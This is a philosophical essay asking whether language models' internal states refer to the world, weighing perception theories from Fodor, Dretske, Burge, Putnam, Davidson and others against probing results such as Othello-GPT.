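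All of this gives the parity reply what it needs about processing. It also comes with a condition, because Fodor did not think that people and computers were on a par when it came to meaning. Suppose that someone asks a machine about baseball records and it prints that Robin Roberts won 28 games. Fodor denies that the machine has referred to Roberts. Yet when Fodor himself has the thought, he is surely thinking about Roberts. His formal operations can't be the reason, since the machine performs formal operations too. He suggests that the reason lies in how he and Roberts are causally situated in the world. (John Searle makes a related case against giving a computer a camera.)

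An objector can therefore accept everything Fodor writes about the mind and still deny that a language model refers to anything. But the objector's reason has to be that the causal relation is missing. It can't be that the model's states depend only on the form of its input, because by the formality condition the same is true of Fodor's states when he thinks about Roberts.

Fodor also doubted that there would ever be a science of that relation. To state a law about how thoughts of salt connect with salt, a psychologist would have to describe salt in terms that figure in laws of nature, presumably as sodium chloride, and that description wasn't available before chemistry. Since people can think about anything, a general science of what thoughts are about would have to wait until every other science was complete. Perhaps this requirement is too strict, since children refer to salt without knowing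 any chemistry, and a theory might explain in rougher terms how they do it. But if Fodor is right, it will be hard to say in any detail what the model is missing.

Daniel Dennett drew a different lesson from a similar picture. In an overview of his work in philosophy, he described brains as "syntactic engines that can mimic the competence of semantic engines." A semantic engine would respond directly to what its states mean. Dennett thought nothing could do that, but that evolution could design brains that reliably do the right thing from the point of view of meaning, and so approximate the sensitivity to meaning that everyday talk about the mind takes for granted. He dated the idea to a 1969 book and called it the foundation of everything he had done since.

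Dennett and Fodor disagreed over whether human meaning is special. Dennett once offered Fodor an apparently simple case of error, a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal slug as a coin. Fodor dismissed the example, arguing that artifacts have only the meaning that people lend them. Dennett held that nothing, including people, has any other kind. His view slightly complicates the parity reply, whose third premise is that some human states have meaning. Dennett accepts that premise only in the sense that a good enough imitation of a semantic engine counts as having meaning. By that standard, whether a language model's states have meaning depends on how good its imitation is and how widely it holds up, which experimenters can investigate. The fact that those states are functions of its input is then irrelevant.

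### A brain behind a boundary

In *The Predictive Mind* (2013), the philosopher Jakob Hohwy defends a recent version of Helmholtz's view. He argues that the brain continually predicts its sensory input from a model of what is causing that input. When the input differs from the prediction, the brain either revises the model or prompts a movement that makes the input match the prediction. A person's perception is the brain's current best hypothesis about the causes of the input.

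One of his favourite examples is the rubber hand illusion. An experimenter hides a volunteer's hand behind a screen, puts a rubber hand in view, and strokes both with brushes in the same rhythm. Many volunteers soon report feeling the touch on the rubber hand, even though they know it is rubber. The touches they see and the touches they feel arrive together, and the hypothesis that there is a single hand best predicts this.

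In *The Self-Evidencing Brain* (2016), Hohwy argues that the senses form a boundary the brain can't get behind, a consequence of the predictive theory that many people find uncomfortable. The brain can test a hypothesis about the world only against more sensory input. This is nearly identical to the parity reply's claim about people, and Hohwy also admits that perception is indirect and could in principle be wrong across the board. Andy Clark, another of the theory's main defenders, rejects the picture of a brain shut off behind its senses and stresses how closely perception is tied to action. The theory is still a hypothesis about brains, with a good deal of suggestive evidence and some persistent critics, so it would be unwise to rest the parity reply on it alone.

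Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then a researcher at Google, explicitly made the comparison with language models in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* (2022), written after long exchanges with LaMDA, the company's dialogue model. He claims that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense", whereas Goldstein and Levinstein argue only that learning from statistical patterns doesn't rule out understanding.

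Quine's and Hohwy's claims about people don't support so strong a claim. It isn't even clear that text counts as sensory input in the relevant sense. Chalmers distinguishes three features in the ordinary idea of a sense: it receives input from outside, it involves a rich kind of experience, and it represents things in an analog or picture-like way. A language model receives outside input when it reads tokens, but that doesn't settle whether it has the other two features or whether meaning requires them.

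### Information in the light

The American psychologist James Gibson rejected the tradition from Berkeley to Helmholtz. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), he argued that the light around a perceiver already has a structure specific to the surfaces it has bounced off. A perceiver who moves about picks up that structure directly, without starting from meaningless sensations, inferring their causes or forming an inner picture. Fodor lists Gibson among the naturalists, who think psychology should study an organism's dealings with its surroundings and not what goes on in a mind considered by itself.

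An example that David Lee, a psychologist influenced by Gibson, worked out in the 1970s shows what kind of structure this is. Suppose that a ball of width *s* is at distance *d* and approaching at a steady speed *v*. The angle it takes up in the visual field is about θ = s/d, and that angle grows at a rate of about sv/d². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

(s/d) / (sv/d²) = d/v,

which is the time left until the ball arrives. The size has cancelled out, and a perceiver needs to know neither the distance nor the speed. If the ball takes up 2 degrees and is growing by 4 degrees a second, it will arrive in about half a second.

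Gibson would say that the time to contact is in the light, to be picked up, but it is still a function of the light that reaches the eye. The two angles determine the answer, whether a nervous system computes it step by step or resonates to it. Gibson denies that signals are meaningless until the brain interprets them and that perceiving consists in interpreting them, but he doesn't deny that what people perceive depends on what reaches their senses.

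In one respect he makes the dependence stronger than Helmholtz did. If the light really does specify the surroundings, then the input settles how things are, much as a list of moves settles the position on an Othello board. An objector who argues that Othello-GPT's board is nothing more than its input in another arrangement would then have to argue the same about Gibson's perceiver. (Critics of Gibson doubt that light specifies as much as he thought.)

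The objector's contrast between perceiving and being told supports his case better than the bare point about functions does. Light is specific to surfaces because of the laws of optics, whereas a sentence about a surface depends on a speaker, who chose what to mention and may be mistaken. Someone who doubts what they see can also look more closely, while a description contains only limited detail. These are real differences in how light and text carry information, and the point about functions ignores them.

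### Seeing and seeming to see

Disjunctivists, among them the philosophers J. M. Hinton and M. G. F. Martin, deny the parity reply's first premise more directly. They hold that seeing a thing and hallucinating it are different kinds of state, even when the person can't tell them apart and the same signals are passing along the same nerves. On their view, when someone sees a dagger, the dagger itself is part of the experience. A hallucination contains no dagger, so it must be a different kind of state. The name "disjunctivist" comes from the "or" in their claim that a person to whom a dagger seems to be present is either seeing one or merely having an experience like that of seeing one. Fodor reports an early version of this idea. If there had been a dagger in front of Macbeth, he would have been seeing and not hallucinating, "And what could be more different than that?"

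If this is right, seeing isn't a function of sensory signals, because the signals can be the same while the states differ. Fodor agrees about the word "see". Because nobody can see what isn't there, he concludes that a psychology that obeys the formality condition can't, strictly speaking, have a theory of seeing.

Disjunctivists count the dagger as part of the state, and we could describe a language model's states in the same way. Suppose one model reads a true report that a certain door is open, and an exact copy of it reads the same words in a report that someone made up. Their activations are identical, but only the first model's state can be traced back to a door. If we include that history in the state, the two states differ although the text is the same. The model's state is then not a function of its text either, and the first premise of the input-function objection is false. If we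 instead leave both the dagger and the door out of the description, the premise is true of both the model and Macbeth. The objection fails either way, unless someone explains why outside things should count for people and not for models.

A disjunctivist may have such an explanation. Seeing a dagger puts the dagger before the mind, and reading about one does not, so a text-trained model never gets into the good state. That may be so, but people also have meaningful thoughts about things they know only from reading, even though those things are not before the mind in this sense. To conclude that the model's states are about nothing because it never sees a dagger, a disjunctivist needs an argument about where meaning comes from, one showing that thoughts about unseen things get their meaning from things the thinker has seen.

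### Causes and reasons

John McDowell argues in *Mind and World* (1994) that a sensory impact can cause someone to hold a belief, and can excuse them for holding it, but can't give them a reason for it. He compares this to a person who has been banished from a place and is dropped back there by a tornado. The tornado excuses her being there, but it doesn't show that she had any right to be.

McDowell criticizes Quine, among others, for describing sentences as facing "the tribunal of sensory evidence" while counting only the stimulation of receptors as sensory evidence. McDowell objects that a tribunal delivers verdicts, and a burst of nerve impulses can no more do that than a tornado can. He holds that experience has conceptual content from the start. On his view, a person who looks at the door sees *that it is open*, which can be a reason for a belief.

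In *The Content of Perceptual Experience*, from the same year, McDowell accepts much of Dennett's account of the brain as a syntactic engine. He argues that what happens inside a frog's head may well be purely syntactic, but that the perceiver is the whole frog. The processing in its head makes perception possible but is not itself perception. When scientists write that one part of a brain tells another part about a fly, he considers this useful but not literally true.

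McDowell can grant that everything in a person's nervous system depends on the signals that reach it. He denies that perceiving consists in this dependence, and he denies that signals alone could justify a belief. Neither denial supports the input-function objection, because neither implies that dependence on input is a sign that meaning is absent.

McDowell's view counts against some of the enthusiasm about probes. A state that a probe recovers from a network is more like a state inside the frog's head than like anything the frog perceives. On his terms, calling that state a belief about the board would be speaking loosely. But he would say the same about the neurons that track an open door in a human brain. In the human case there is also a person, who sees the door and can give a reason for thinking it open. To show that a text-trained model is worse off, someone who follows McDowell would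 have to argue that nothing in its case corresponds to the person.

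## Whether a state is about the signal or about the world

When someone sees a cat, light bounces off the cat, forms an image on the retina and sets off impulses in the optic nerve. The impulses lead to a state further back in the brain. The cat helped to cause that state, but so did the retinal image and the impulses, which are much closer to it. Philosophers call it the distality problem to explain why the state is about the cat and not about these closer causes. A solution also has to rule out more distant causes, such as the sun and the cat's mother, because the state isn't about them either.

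The input-function objection raises the same problem for language models. Someone empties a beaker and writes this down, and a model's activations change as it processes the words. According to the objection, the activations are about only the words, not the event they describe. The simplest theory of content that would justify this is that a state is about its nearest cause.

The theory that a state is about its nearest cause gives the wrong answers for people. Suppose someone mistakes a fox for a cat at dusk. If their state is about impulses in the optic nerve, they have made no mistake, since the impulses occurred. Two people who look at one cat from opposite ends of a room have different retinal images, so on this theory their states are about different things. People also saw cats for thousands of years before Kepler worked out, in 1604, that the eye forms an image on the retina. The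 theory even implies that most brain states are about activity in neighbouring brain cells, since that is their nearest cause. An objector who relies on it has to deny meaning to human perception as well as to language models.

### Many signals, one state

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske proposed a solution that uses his strict standard for carrying information, which requires a probability of 1.

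Suppose a cat can produce four retinal patterns, one for each side it might show. The four patterns are equally common, they all produce the same brain state, and nothing else produces that state. Given the state, the probability that a cat is there is 1, but the probability of the front-view pattern is only 0.25. The state therefore carries the information that a cat is present, but not which pattern is on the retina.

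One difficulty is that, given the state, the probability that *one or another* of the four patterns occurred is also 1, so perhaps the state is about that. Dretske answered in a later essay, *Misrepresentation* (1986), that an animal that can learn keeps acquiring new signs of the same thing. A person may learn to recognize a cat by the bell on its collar, for example. Any list of signals soon goes out of date, but the signals are all still signs of the cat. This helps, although a critic can still say that a complete list exists at any given moment, however long it is.

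Text also offers many signals for one situation. "Anna emptied the first beaker" and "There is nothing left in the first beaker" describe the same result, and so do their French translations. Experimenters can test whether a model maps all of these to one internal state, and the probing results suggest that models often do, at least in part. For example, the people who wrote the Alchemy instructions chose their own words, but a single linear probe could still read the states of many of the beakers from T5's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who used linear probes to recover the locations of places from the activations of Llama-2 models, which were trained only on text. The representations were similar for cities and landmarks, and rewording the prompt made little difference.

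Games allow a stricter test, because players can often reach the same position by different orders of moves. Two move lists that lead to the same position allow the same continuations, so a model with one state per position should treat them alike. Vafa and colleagues (2024) built tests on this principle and applied them to Othello, navigation and logic puzzles. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, models that did well on older tests differed considerably in how coherent their internal models were.

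So text-trained models meet Dretske's condition unevenly. A critic can add that a state that many wordings produce may be about that whole class of wordings, not the beaker. But the four retinal patterns raise the same worry, and anyone who thinks Dretske answered it for cats needs to explain why his answer fails for beakers.

### The same size at twice the distance

Tyler Burge argues in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) that many sensory states are not about distal things. Some bacteria, for example, swim towards sugar, guided by the amount of sugar at their own surface. A biologist can explain everything they do by what happens at that surface, without supposing that the bacteria represent anything further away. Burge calls this kind of sensitivity sensory registration and distinguishes it from perception. He thinks the mark of perception is perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent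 a distal feature as the same while the proximal signals from it change.

Size is a simple example. A thing of height *s* at distance *d* takes up an angle of about *s/d* radians in the visual field. An adult 1.8 metres tall takes up 0.18 radians (about 10 degrees) at 10 metres and 0.09 radians (about 5 degrees) at 20 metres, but doesn't look half as tall at 20 metres. A child 0.9 metres tall at 10 metres also takes up 0.09 radians, but looks smaller than the adult at 20 metres.

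| Who | Distance | Visual angle | Angle × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10 m | 0.18 rad | 1.8 m |
| Adult | 20 m | 0.09 rad | 1.8 m |
| Child | 10 m | 0.09 rad | 0.9 m |

To get these cases right, the visual system has to combine the angle with evidence about distance, in effect multiplying the two. Apparent size then stays the same when the angle changes, and it can differ when the angle is the same. Apparent size can also be wrong. If a viewer takes the adult at 20 metres to be 10 metres away, the adult will look 0.9 metres tall. The eye has registered the angle correctly, so the mistake has to be about something else, most obviously the person's size. This seems to me the best reason to say that the state was about the person's size all along.

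Apparent size is still a function of sensory signals, because the evidence about distance also comes through the senses. Burge's mark of perception is therefore also a computation on the input.

Someone reading letters has a similar task with dates. "Yesterday" in a letter of 5 May and "two days ago" in a letter of 6 May both refer to 4 May, while "yesterday" refers to a different day in each letter. The reader has to combine the phrase with the date at the top of the page, as the visual system combines angle with distance. If both letters produced the same internal state for 4 May in a model, and that state changed in the right way when an experimenter altered the date at the top, the model would have something like constancy for days.

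Burge, who is writing about the senses, would not accept this as enough. He holds that what a perceptual state represents depends partly on a history of causal interaction between creatures and the features they perceive. Someone who agrees with him has a reason to treat the letter-reading model differently from a person who sees an adult across a field, because the model lacks that interaction. Computing estimates from input does not distinguish the two, since both do it.

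### What selection kept a state for

Teleosemantics explains a state's content by its function, and its function by its history. For example, a heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Hearts still exist because pumping, not the noise, helped the ancestors of the animals that have them, so pumping is the heart's function.

Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the idea with an example from Karen Neander. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving things. Natural selection kept it because toads that had it caught more flies, so on Neander's view the state represents small, dark, moving things. The account also allows for error, because a state that occurs when no such thing is there has failed to do what selection kept it for.

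But the theory still faces the distality problem. The toad's state also responds to a dark spot moving across the retina, and toads that responded to such spots caught more flies too. Neander answers in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) that toads respond to the spot as a means of responding to the prey, and not the other way round. Peter Schulte argues in *Perceiving the World Outside* (2018) that her theory still doesn't secure distal content, and he appeals to constancy mechanisms to solve the problem. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), starts from what a system reliably achieves and asks which relation between its states and the world explains that success. The toad gets fed because its state correlates with prey. The state's correlation with retinal spots helps only because the spots correlate with prey.

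Burge rejects this approach, arguing that selection rewards success rather than accuracy. An animal whose alarm goes off at every rustle may outlive one that is usually right about predators. Teleosemanticists admit such cases but reply that a system of representations wouldn't be worth having unless it was accurate enough, often enough.

Goldstein and Levinstein think a network's training counts as selection, because it keeps the settings that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an animal to reproduce. They note that mutations are random, whereas training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the error. They don't think this difference matters, since both processes set a standard for normal and abnormal performance. If they are right, we still need to find out which states training keeps, and why.

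### Two conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière make the fullest attempt to apply teleosemantics to language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023; final version 2026). They distinguish five things that people call grounding and argue that only one of them, referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing it represents. What they call sensorimotor grounding only connects a word to images or movements within the same system. Berkeley's perceiver achieves something like this by pairing sights with touches, which leaves open how either is about anything outside the perceiver. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters for language models, but maintains that the vector grounding problem, the question of whether the models' states are about anything outside language, remains unsolved.

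On their account, a referentially grounded state must carry information about something in the world, and selection or learning must have kept the state because it carries that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the first condition easy to meet, because the world has shaped text through the people who wrote it. The connection is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. In a later post for the Brains Blog, they acknowledge that depending *completely* on other people's reports makes language models substantially different from animals.

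The second condition is harder to meet, and they offer two arguments that text-only models can meet it. One concerns the training chatbots receive after learning to predict text. In a simplified version, judges choose the more accurate of two answers, and further training makes that answer more probable and the other less probable. Internal states that help the model give accurate answers persist. Because accuracy depends on how things are in the world, those states acquire the function of tracking the world. They keep that function even when the model is wrong, as the toad's state does when the toad snaps at nothing.

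In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Jumbly Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure determined whether the models have content, when that procedure isn't what makes them impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content is independent of being impressive, since simple animals have states with content and a complex system might produce impressive output without any.

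I think a more serious difficulty is that judges reward answers they *believe* are accurate, so when they all share a mistake, training favours it. The judge's choice is the proximal signal and the fact is the distal one, so the distality problem now arises in the feedback. A defender could adapt Neander's answer and say developers collect judgments in order to get accurate answers. But then the function of the model's states depends partly on what the developers want, and the argument was supposed to show that the states have content independently of anyone's interpretation.

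The other argument, which they put forward more tentatively, concerns text prediction alone. There are far more descriptions than situations. Suppose a body of text covers 1,000 situations in 1,000 wordings each. A network that memorized what follows each wording would have to store a million continuations. A network that first worked out the situation would need to store only 1,000, plus whatever it takes to get from a wording to a situation. That addition is small only if the wordings share vocabulary and grammar, as they do in a real language. Training should then favour states that track the situation, because they let the network predict text while storing less.

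Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear directions in its activations encode the board if one labels each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the viewpoint of the player to move. When they flipped a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking the board. They add that games have unusually strict rules, and that in ordinary text the argument presumably holds only in limited areas.

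They are less confident about CLIP, a network trained to match photographs with their captions. CLIP connects words with images, so it has some sensorimotor grounding. But its training rewards only matching, and they see no obvious pressure on it to track the world beyond what matching requires. A text-only chatbot may therefore meet the conditions while CLIP fails them.

This result is less secure than it looks. There are also far more possible photographs of dogs than kinds of dog, so a network that identified what each photograph shows should need to store less. If that argument works for text, it's hard to see why it wouldn't work for CLIP. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the rules of a game give a clearer learning signal than captions do, but most ordinary text is closer to captions than to Othello in how clear its rules are. The contrast with CLIP holds up better for chatbots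 that judges have trained for accuracy, since CLIP's training had no such stage.

### What next-token training selects for

The strongest reply is that text prediction selects only for states about text. The outcome of training depends only on how the predicted token compares with the actual one. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's immediate function is to predict tokens and that this function lies wholly within language, but they think it can serve further functions that involve the world. A critic can deny this by pointing to cases where the text and the world do not match.

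Suppose that 90 of every 100 documents on the subject claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the other 10 correctly deny it. If nothing else distinguishes the documents, a model that gives the false claim a probability of 0.9 has an average prediction error of

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

A model that gives the truth a probability of 0.9 does much worse:

−0.9 log₂ 0.1 − 0.1 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 3.0 bits.

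Training will make the second model more like the first. Toads face the opposite pressure, because a toad that snaps at a spot with no fly behind it gets nothing to eat.

The calculation shows that training doesn't reward a model for producing true statements, but the model could still have internal states that track what is true. Real documents do differ in other ways, and a model that can distinguish careful writers from careless ones will predict both better. Tracking the facts as well as who is likely to get them wrong may help, just as a teacher who knows the right answer is better at predicting a pupil's mistakes.

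Goldstein and Levinstein's point about physics textbooks matters here. They say that, in teleosemantic terms, training a model to predict words could select for the ability to track features of the world, because tracking them is a means of predicting the words. A critic might object that the toad responds to the signal as a means of responding to the world, whereas the model would track the world as a means of predicting the signal. But tracking the world can be a function of the model's state even if it is only a means to prediction. Hearts pump blood as a means of getting oxygen to the muscles, and pumping is still their function. Likewise, if training kept a state because it tracks the board, then tracking the board is one of its functions, even though the board mattered only for predicting the next move.

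It is hard to show that training kept the state for *that* reason. In Othello the list of moves determines the position, so a state that tracks the position will always match one that sorts move lists by which moves can legally follow. Success in training is therefore no reason to prefer one description to the other. Shea's approach might provide a reason, because the rules of the game concern discs and squares, and they explain why the predictions succeed. In ordinary text the two kinds of state can differ, since reports are sometimes false. But there is much less experimental evidence there, and nobody has yet traced a state in a large language model back through training to show that it persisted because it tracked the world.

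On Hohwy's account, the brain also learns by correcting its predictions of its own input. If learning from signals can only produce states about signals, then much of what people learn through perception is about signals too. A critic can still reply that the human prior has a different origin, since it came from evolution, where the feedback consisted of food, injury and death.

Another possibility is that the states of language models refer to things only at second hand. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) traces a chain from things in the world to human practice, from practice to language, and from language through training to a model's internal states. It concludes that human practice remains the source of any grounding. Whether this connection is good enough depends on one's view of causal contact.

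Even if the states have content, they may not be about what people would expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's training history may lead it to track features of the world that match no human concept. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of their post, objects that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that might hold an oven at a set temperature, until their internal states guide successful behaviour, and he asks how a model differs. A teleosemanticist can accept that some very simple devices have states with content, because this is a much weaker claim than that they have minds.

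Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine an untrained network that happens by chance to start with exactly the same weights as a trained one. It would turn every text into the same activations as the trained network, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states would be about nothing, because no history connects them to the world. They say the same about a perfect duplicate of a person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Many people find this hard to believe of the person. But if they are right, two systems can compute the same function of the same input while only one of them has states about the world.

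Someone who doubts that history matters so much can reach a similar conclusion from Dretske's theory. If the cues that people use to judge distance had nothing to do with how far away things are, the same visual system would still turn the same signals into the same states, but those states would no longer carry the information about size that they carry in our world. So for both people and language models, knowing that a state is a function of the input isn't enough to determine what the state is about.

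## Whether causal contact separates perception from text

Suppose a mechanic fits two identical gauges to a boat, one to the fuel tank and one to the water tank. Both receive the same voltage and point to a quarter full, but one indicates fuel and the other water. This difference comes entirely from what caused the voltage in each gauge, since the gauges are the same inside.

Critics of language models can use the same idea against the parity reply. They can grant that a person and a machine might compute the same function of the same signals, but still hold that the two differ in meaning because different things caused the signals. On this view, perceivers have causal contact with the world that text-trained models lack. Causal contact here means the kind of causal route from things in the world to a system's states that is said to fix what those states are about.

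A critic who gives this answer abandons the input-function objection as first stated and now has to show that text has the wrong sort of causes.

### An ant, a machine and a vat

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the classic case in the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). An ant crawling across sand happens to trace a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill or a picture of him. Putnam thinks most people would agree, on a little reflection, that the line doesn't depict Churchill, however good the likeness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, the principle behind his argument is that a term refers to an object only if there is an appropriate causal connection between them. The principle therefore depends heavily on which connections count as appropriate.

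Putnam then imagines a machine that can talk about apples, fields and steeples well enough to pass for a person. But it has no eyes, ears or body, and its program has no rules that lead from experiences to words or from words to actions. An apple's presence can't prompt it to say "apple", and it can't reach for one. Putnam concludes that it doesn't refer to apples. Its sentences resemble talk about apples only as the ant's line resembles Churchill. Two such machines could go on fooling each other forever, even if the rest of the world disappeared.

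Putnam noticed a difference between the machine and the ant. The ant could have traced the same line if Churchill had never existed, but the machine's programmers had seen apples and would presumably have written a different program in a world without them. The machine therefore has some causal connection to apples. Putnam thought this connection far too weak for reference, chiefly because the machine is insensitive to whether apples *still* exist. If they all vanished, it would produce the same sentences about them as before.

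This seems too strict, since people still talk about dodos, which died out in the seventeenth century. A defender of Putnam could answer that people would at least notice if apples vanished today. But a language model that received the next morning's newspapers would also write differently about apples, and Putnam's machine might too if someone told it the news.

Putnam's best-known case is the brain in a vat. Suppose that all thinking creatures have only ever been brains in a vat, wired to a computer that sends their nerve endings the same signals that trees and tables would produce. The apparatus came about by chance. When one of these brains thinks "there is a tree", no tree has helped cause the thought. Putnam argues that the brain's word "tree" therefore doesn't refer to trees. It may refer to trees in the computer-generated scene, or to whatever in the computer regularly causes the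 experience of a tree. By the same reasoning, the brain's word "vat" doesn't refer to vats, so the brain can't think that it is a brain in a vat.

The critic needs this kind of case. A brain in a vat and an ordinary brain get the same signals and do the same things with them, yet if Putnam is right, their words refer to different things. But Putnam doesn't claim that the envatted brain's words are empty, since he allows them referents inside the computer. He also has to stipulate that no one who had seen a tree designed the apparatus, whereas people who had seen trees wrote most of the text that language models learn from.

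Putnam's account puts meaning outside the head. *Brains in a Vat* argues that this account, together with assumptions he makes in defending it, implies that people can't know what they mean or think, and that fixing this problem would undermine his argument for the account.

### Davidson's questioner

Donald Davidson (1990), in *Turing's Test*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a questioner could find out from a machine's answers. In Alan Turing's test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Davidson simplifies this to a single object, and the interrogator has to decide whether it thinks. If its answers are in good English, fit the questions and show an apparent knowledge of the world, Davidson accepts that thought must be responsible for them, but the thinking may not be the object's. A programmer could have worked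 out how the words connect with things, and then given the object only the connections between words. The object would then mean nothing by the words on the screen, even though they would have a meaning.

To find out, the interrogator has to see how the object's words depend on things that both of them can observe. Davidson therefore brings the object into the open, but he thinks even this may not be enough. A computer with a camera might print "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range, only because an engineer set it up that way. Davidson compares it to a man who has never seen or heard about dogs but has met "cogs", which look exactly like dogs. When the man first meets a dog and calls it a "dog", he is mistaken, because his word applies to cogs. He is disposed to use the word just as everyone else does, and only his past is different, but Davidson holds that "thought and meaning require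 a history of a particular sort."

In a companion essay, *Representation and Interpretation*, he says that nobody can have a thought about stars, squid or sawdust unless the thought traces back causally to samples of them. He applies this even to a swamp duplicate of himself, which he says would have no thoughts. He doesn't rule out a thinking artifact, provided it has learned from causal interactions with the world.

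Language models fit this argument less well than Davidson's computer does. A language model learns the connections between "dog" and other words in training, rather than having them programmed in. And Davidson specifies that the man who knows only cogs has neither seen *nor heard about* dogs, as if hearing about them could have made a difference. He also says that you don't know a person you have never seen, talked to or corresponded with, which seems to count letters as contact. He does at one point require a history of interaction with objects of the same sort. Read strictly, that would mean that someone who has only read about squid can't think about squid, so presumably the interaction can pass through other people.

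### Text has causes too

Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing causes a language model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this is also a causal chain from cats to internal states, though a longer one than in perception. They add that a causal theory has to allow for several kinds of connection anyway. In an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe, a fall in air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and brings on a storm. The reading represents the storm, although neither causes the other. A printed weather forecast is related to the next day's rain in much the same way.

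Long chains do lose information. Suppose a witness looks at a door and passes on a report of whether it is open, and that each person in the chain, including the witness, gets the message wrong 10% of the time. After *n* people, the chance that the report is right is

½ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ.

That gives 90% after one person, 66% after five and 55% after ten. But several weak chains can together provide strong evidence. If ten separate five-person chains all report that the door is open, and their errors are independent, someone who began with even odds should put the odds at about 900 to 1. Seeing also involves a chain, though usually a much more reliable one than gossip. Still, ten good reports can be better evidence than one glimpse through fog, so the length of the chain can't by itself separate perception from text.

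A more serious problem is that causal chains are too easy to find. Keyboards and copy editors also help to cause text about cats, but nobody thinks the word "cat" refers to them. Fodor proposed a test for which causes count. A painted mule can make someone think of zebras only because zebras do, while zebras would still do so even if painted mules didn't, so the thought is about zebras. The test handles a writer who mistakes a fox for a cat, because that report affects the model as it does only because people generally use "cat" for cats. But it has trouble ruling out the word itself as what a trained model's activations are about, since they would still respond to "cat" if cats stopped causing people to write it. Perception raises the same distality problem, because a person's visual states would still respond to cat-shaped retinal images if cats stopped causing those.

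Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen take a different approach in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), drawing on the view that speakers can inherit reference from the community they got their words from. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that someone who knows only that Feynman was a famous physicist can still refer to Feynman, because a chain of speakers leads back to him. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms when he said "elm" because other people could tell them apart. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the strings a language model learns from have histories of this kind, and that this may be enough for its words to refer. A model gets the name "Churchill" from people who used it for Churchill, while the ant's marks had no such history.

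However, Kripke required that a person who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the speaker they got it from. If language models can't have intentions, the chain of reference doesn't extend to them. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* denies that models have the information they would need to form an intention to refer, but intending to use a word as others do requires very little. Putnam could do it with "elm" even though he couldn't tell elms from beeches. A model would still need that intention, and probing experiments on beakers and game boards don't show that it has one.

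Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment bears directly on text-only systems. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he imagined a planet just like Earth except that its rivers contain XYZ, a different liquid with the same everyday properties as water. Before anyone knew chemistry, "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, even when speakers on the two planets were in the same internal state.

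In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers extends this to two physically identical thinkers whose only input is text. One is on Earth and the other on Twin Earth, and both process the same "water" tokens. Chalmers says the first would refer to H₂O and the second to XYZ, because the people who wrote their texts interacted with different liquids. If language models can refer at all, he sees no obvious reason why their reference couldn't work this way.

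The two thinkers have only text and compute the same function of the same signals, yet they refer to different things because the signals have different causes. The critic's principle therefore isn't by itself a reason to think that text-trained systems refer to nothing. Chalmers's claim is conditional, and he isn't arguing that any existing model thinks or refers. He also expects a text-only thinker to have only a partial grasp of some concepts. Like someone confined to a black-and-white room, it could use "red" knowledgeably by deferring to other people, without knowing what red looks like.

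### Borrowed grounding

Critics can reply that the causal chain from cats to a language model runs through human minds. By the time the word "cat" reaches the model, someone has noticed the animal, recognized it, thought it worth mentioning and chosen a word for it. Light travels from a cat to the eye without any of these steps. On this view, any grounding the model has derives from that of the people who wrote the text.

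*The Cave Allegory Revisited* illustrates the contrast with Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. It compares GPT to a blind oracle in a deeper cave, who can't see even the shadows. The oracle only hears the prisoners talking and tries to predict the next syllable. In this comparison, people do have to infer what the world is like, as the parity reply claims, but the model is one step further from the world than they are.

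The same cave appears in the title of Sergey Levine's *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), which suggests that language models may copy what human minds do from the traces left in text. Training would then be "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". This would explain why language models, which learn by a simple method, have some abilities that resemble those of the mind, without assuming that the brain learns by a similar method. Levine thinks it also explains why models that learn to predict video had not, by mid-2025, achieved the same results as models that learn to predict text. The video models have to learn from video what people have already worked out and written down.

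The comparison with video is fairly weak evidence, since footage is also full of detail that hardly matters and takes a lot of computation to process. Even if Levine is right, his explanation casts doubt on whether models learn as people do, but it doesn't follow that what they copy has lost its connection with the world. Similarly, a tourist's tracing of a map repeats the surveyor's mistakes, but it is still a map of the city even though the tourist hasn't surveyed it.

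Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, do draw a conclusion about grounding. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures map onto one another, to compare two ways of answering a question. In the human way, someone in situation *h* consults texts and interprets them as claims about the world. In the other, the person prompts a language model and interprets its output. The output is sound if the user can read no claim in it that a well-informed person couldn't have drawn from reliable texts:

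P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h).

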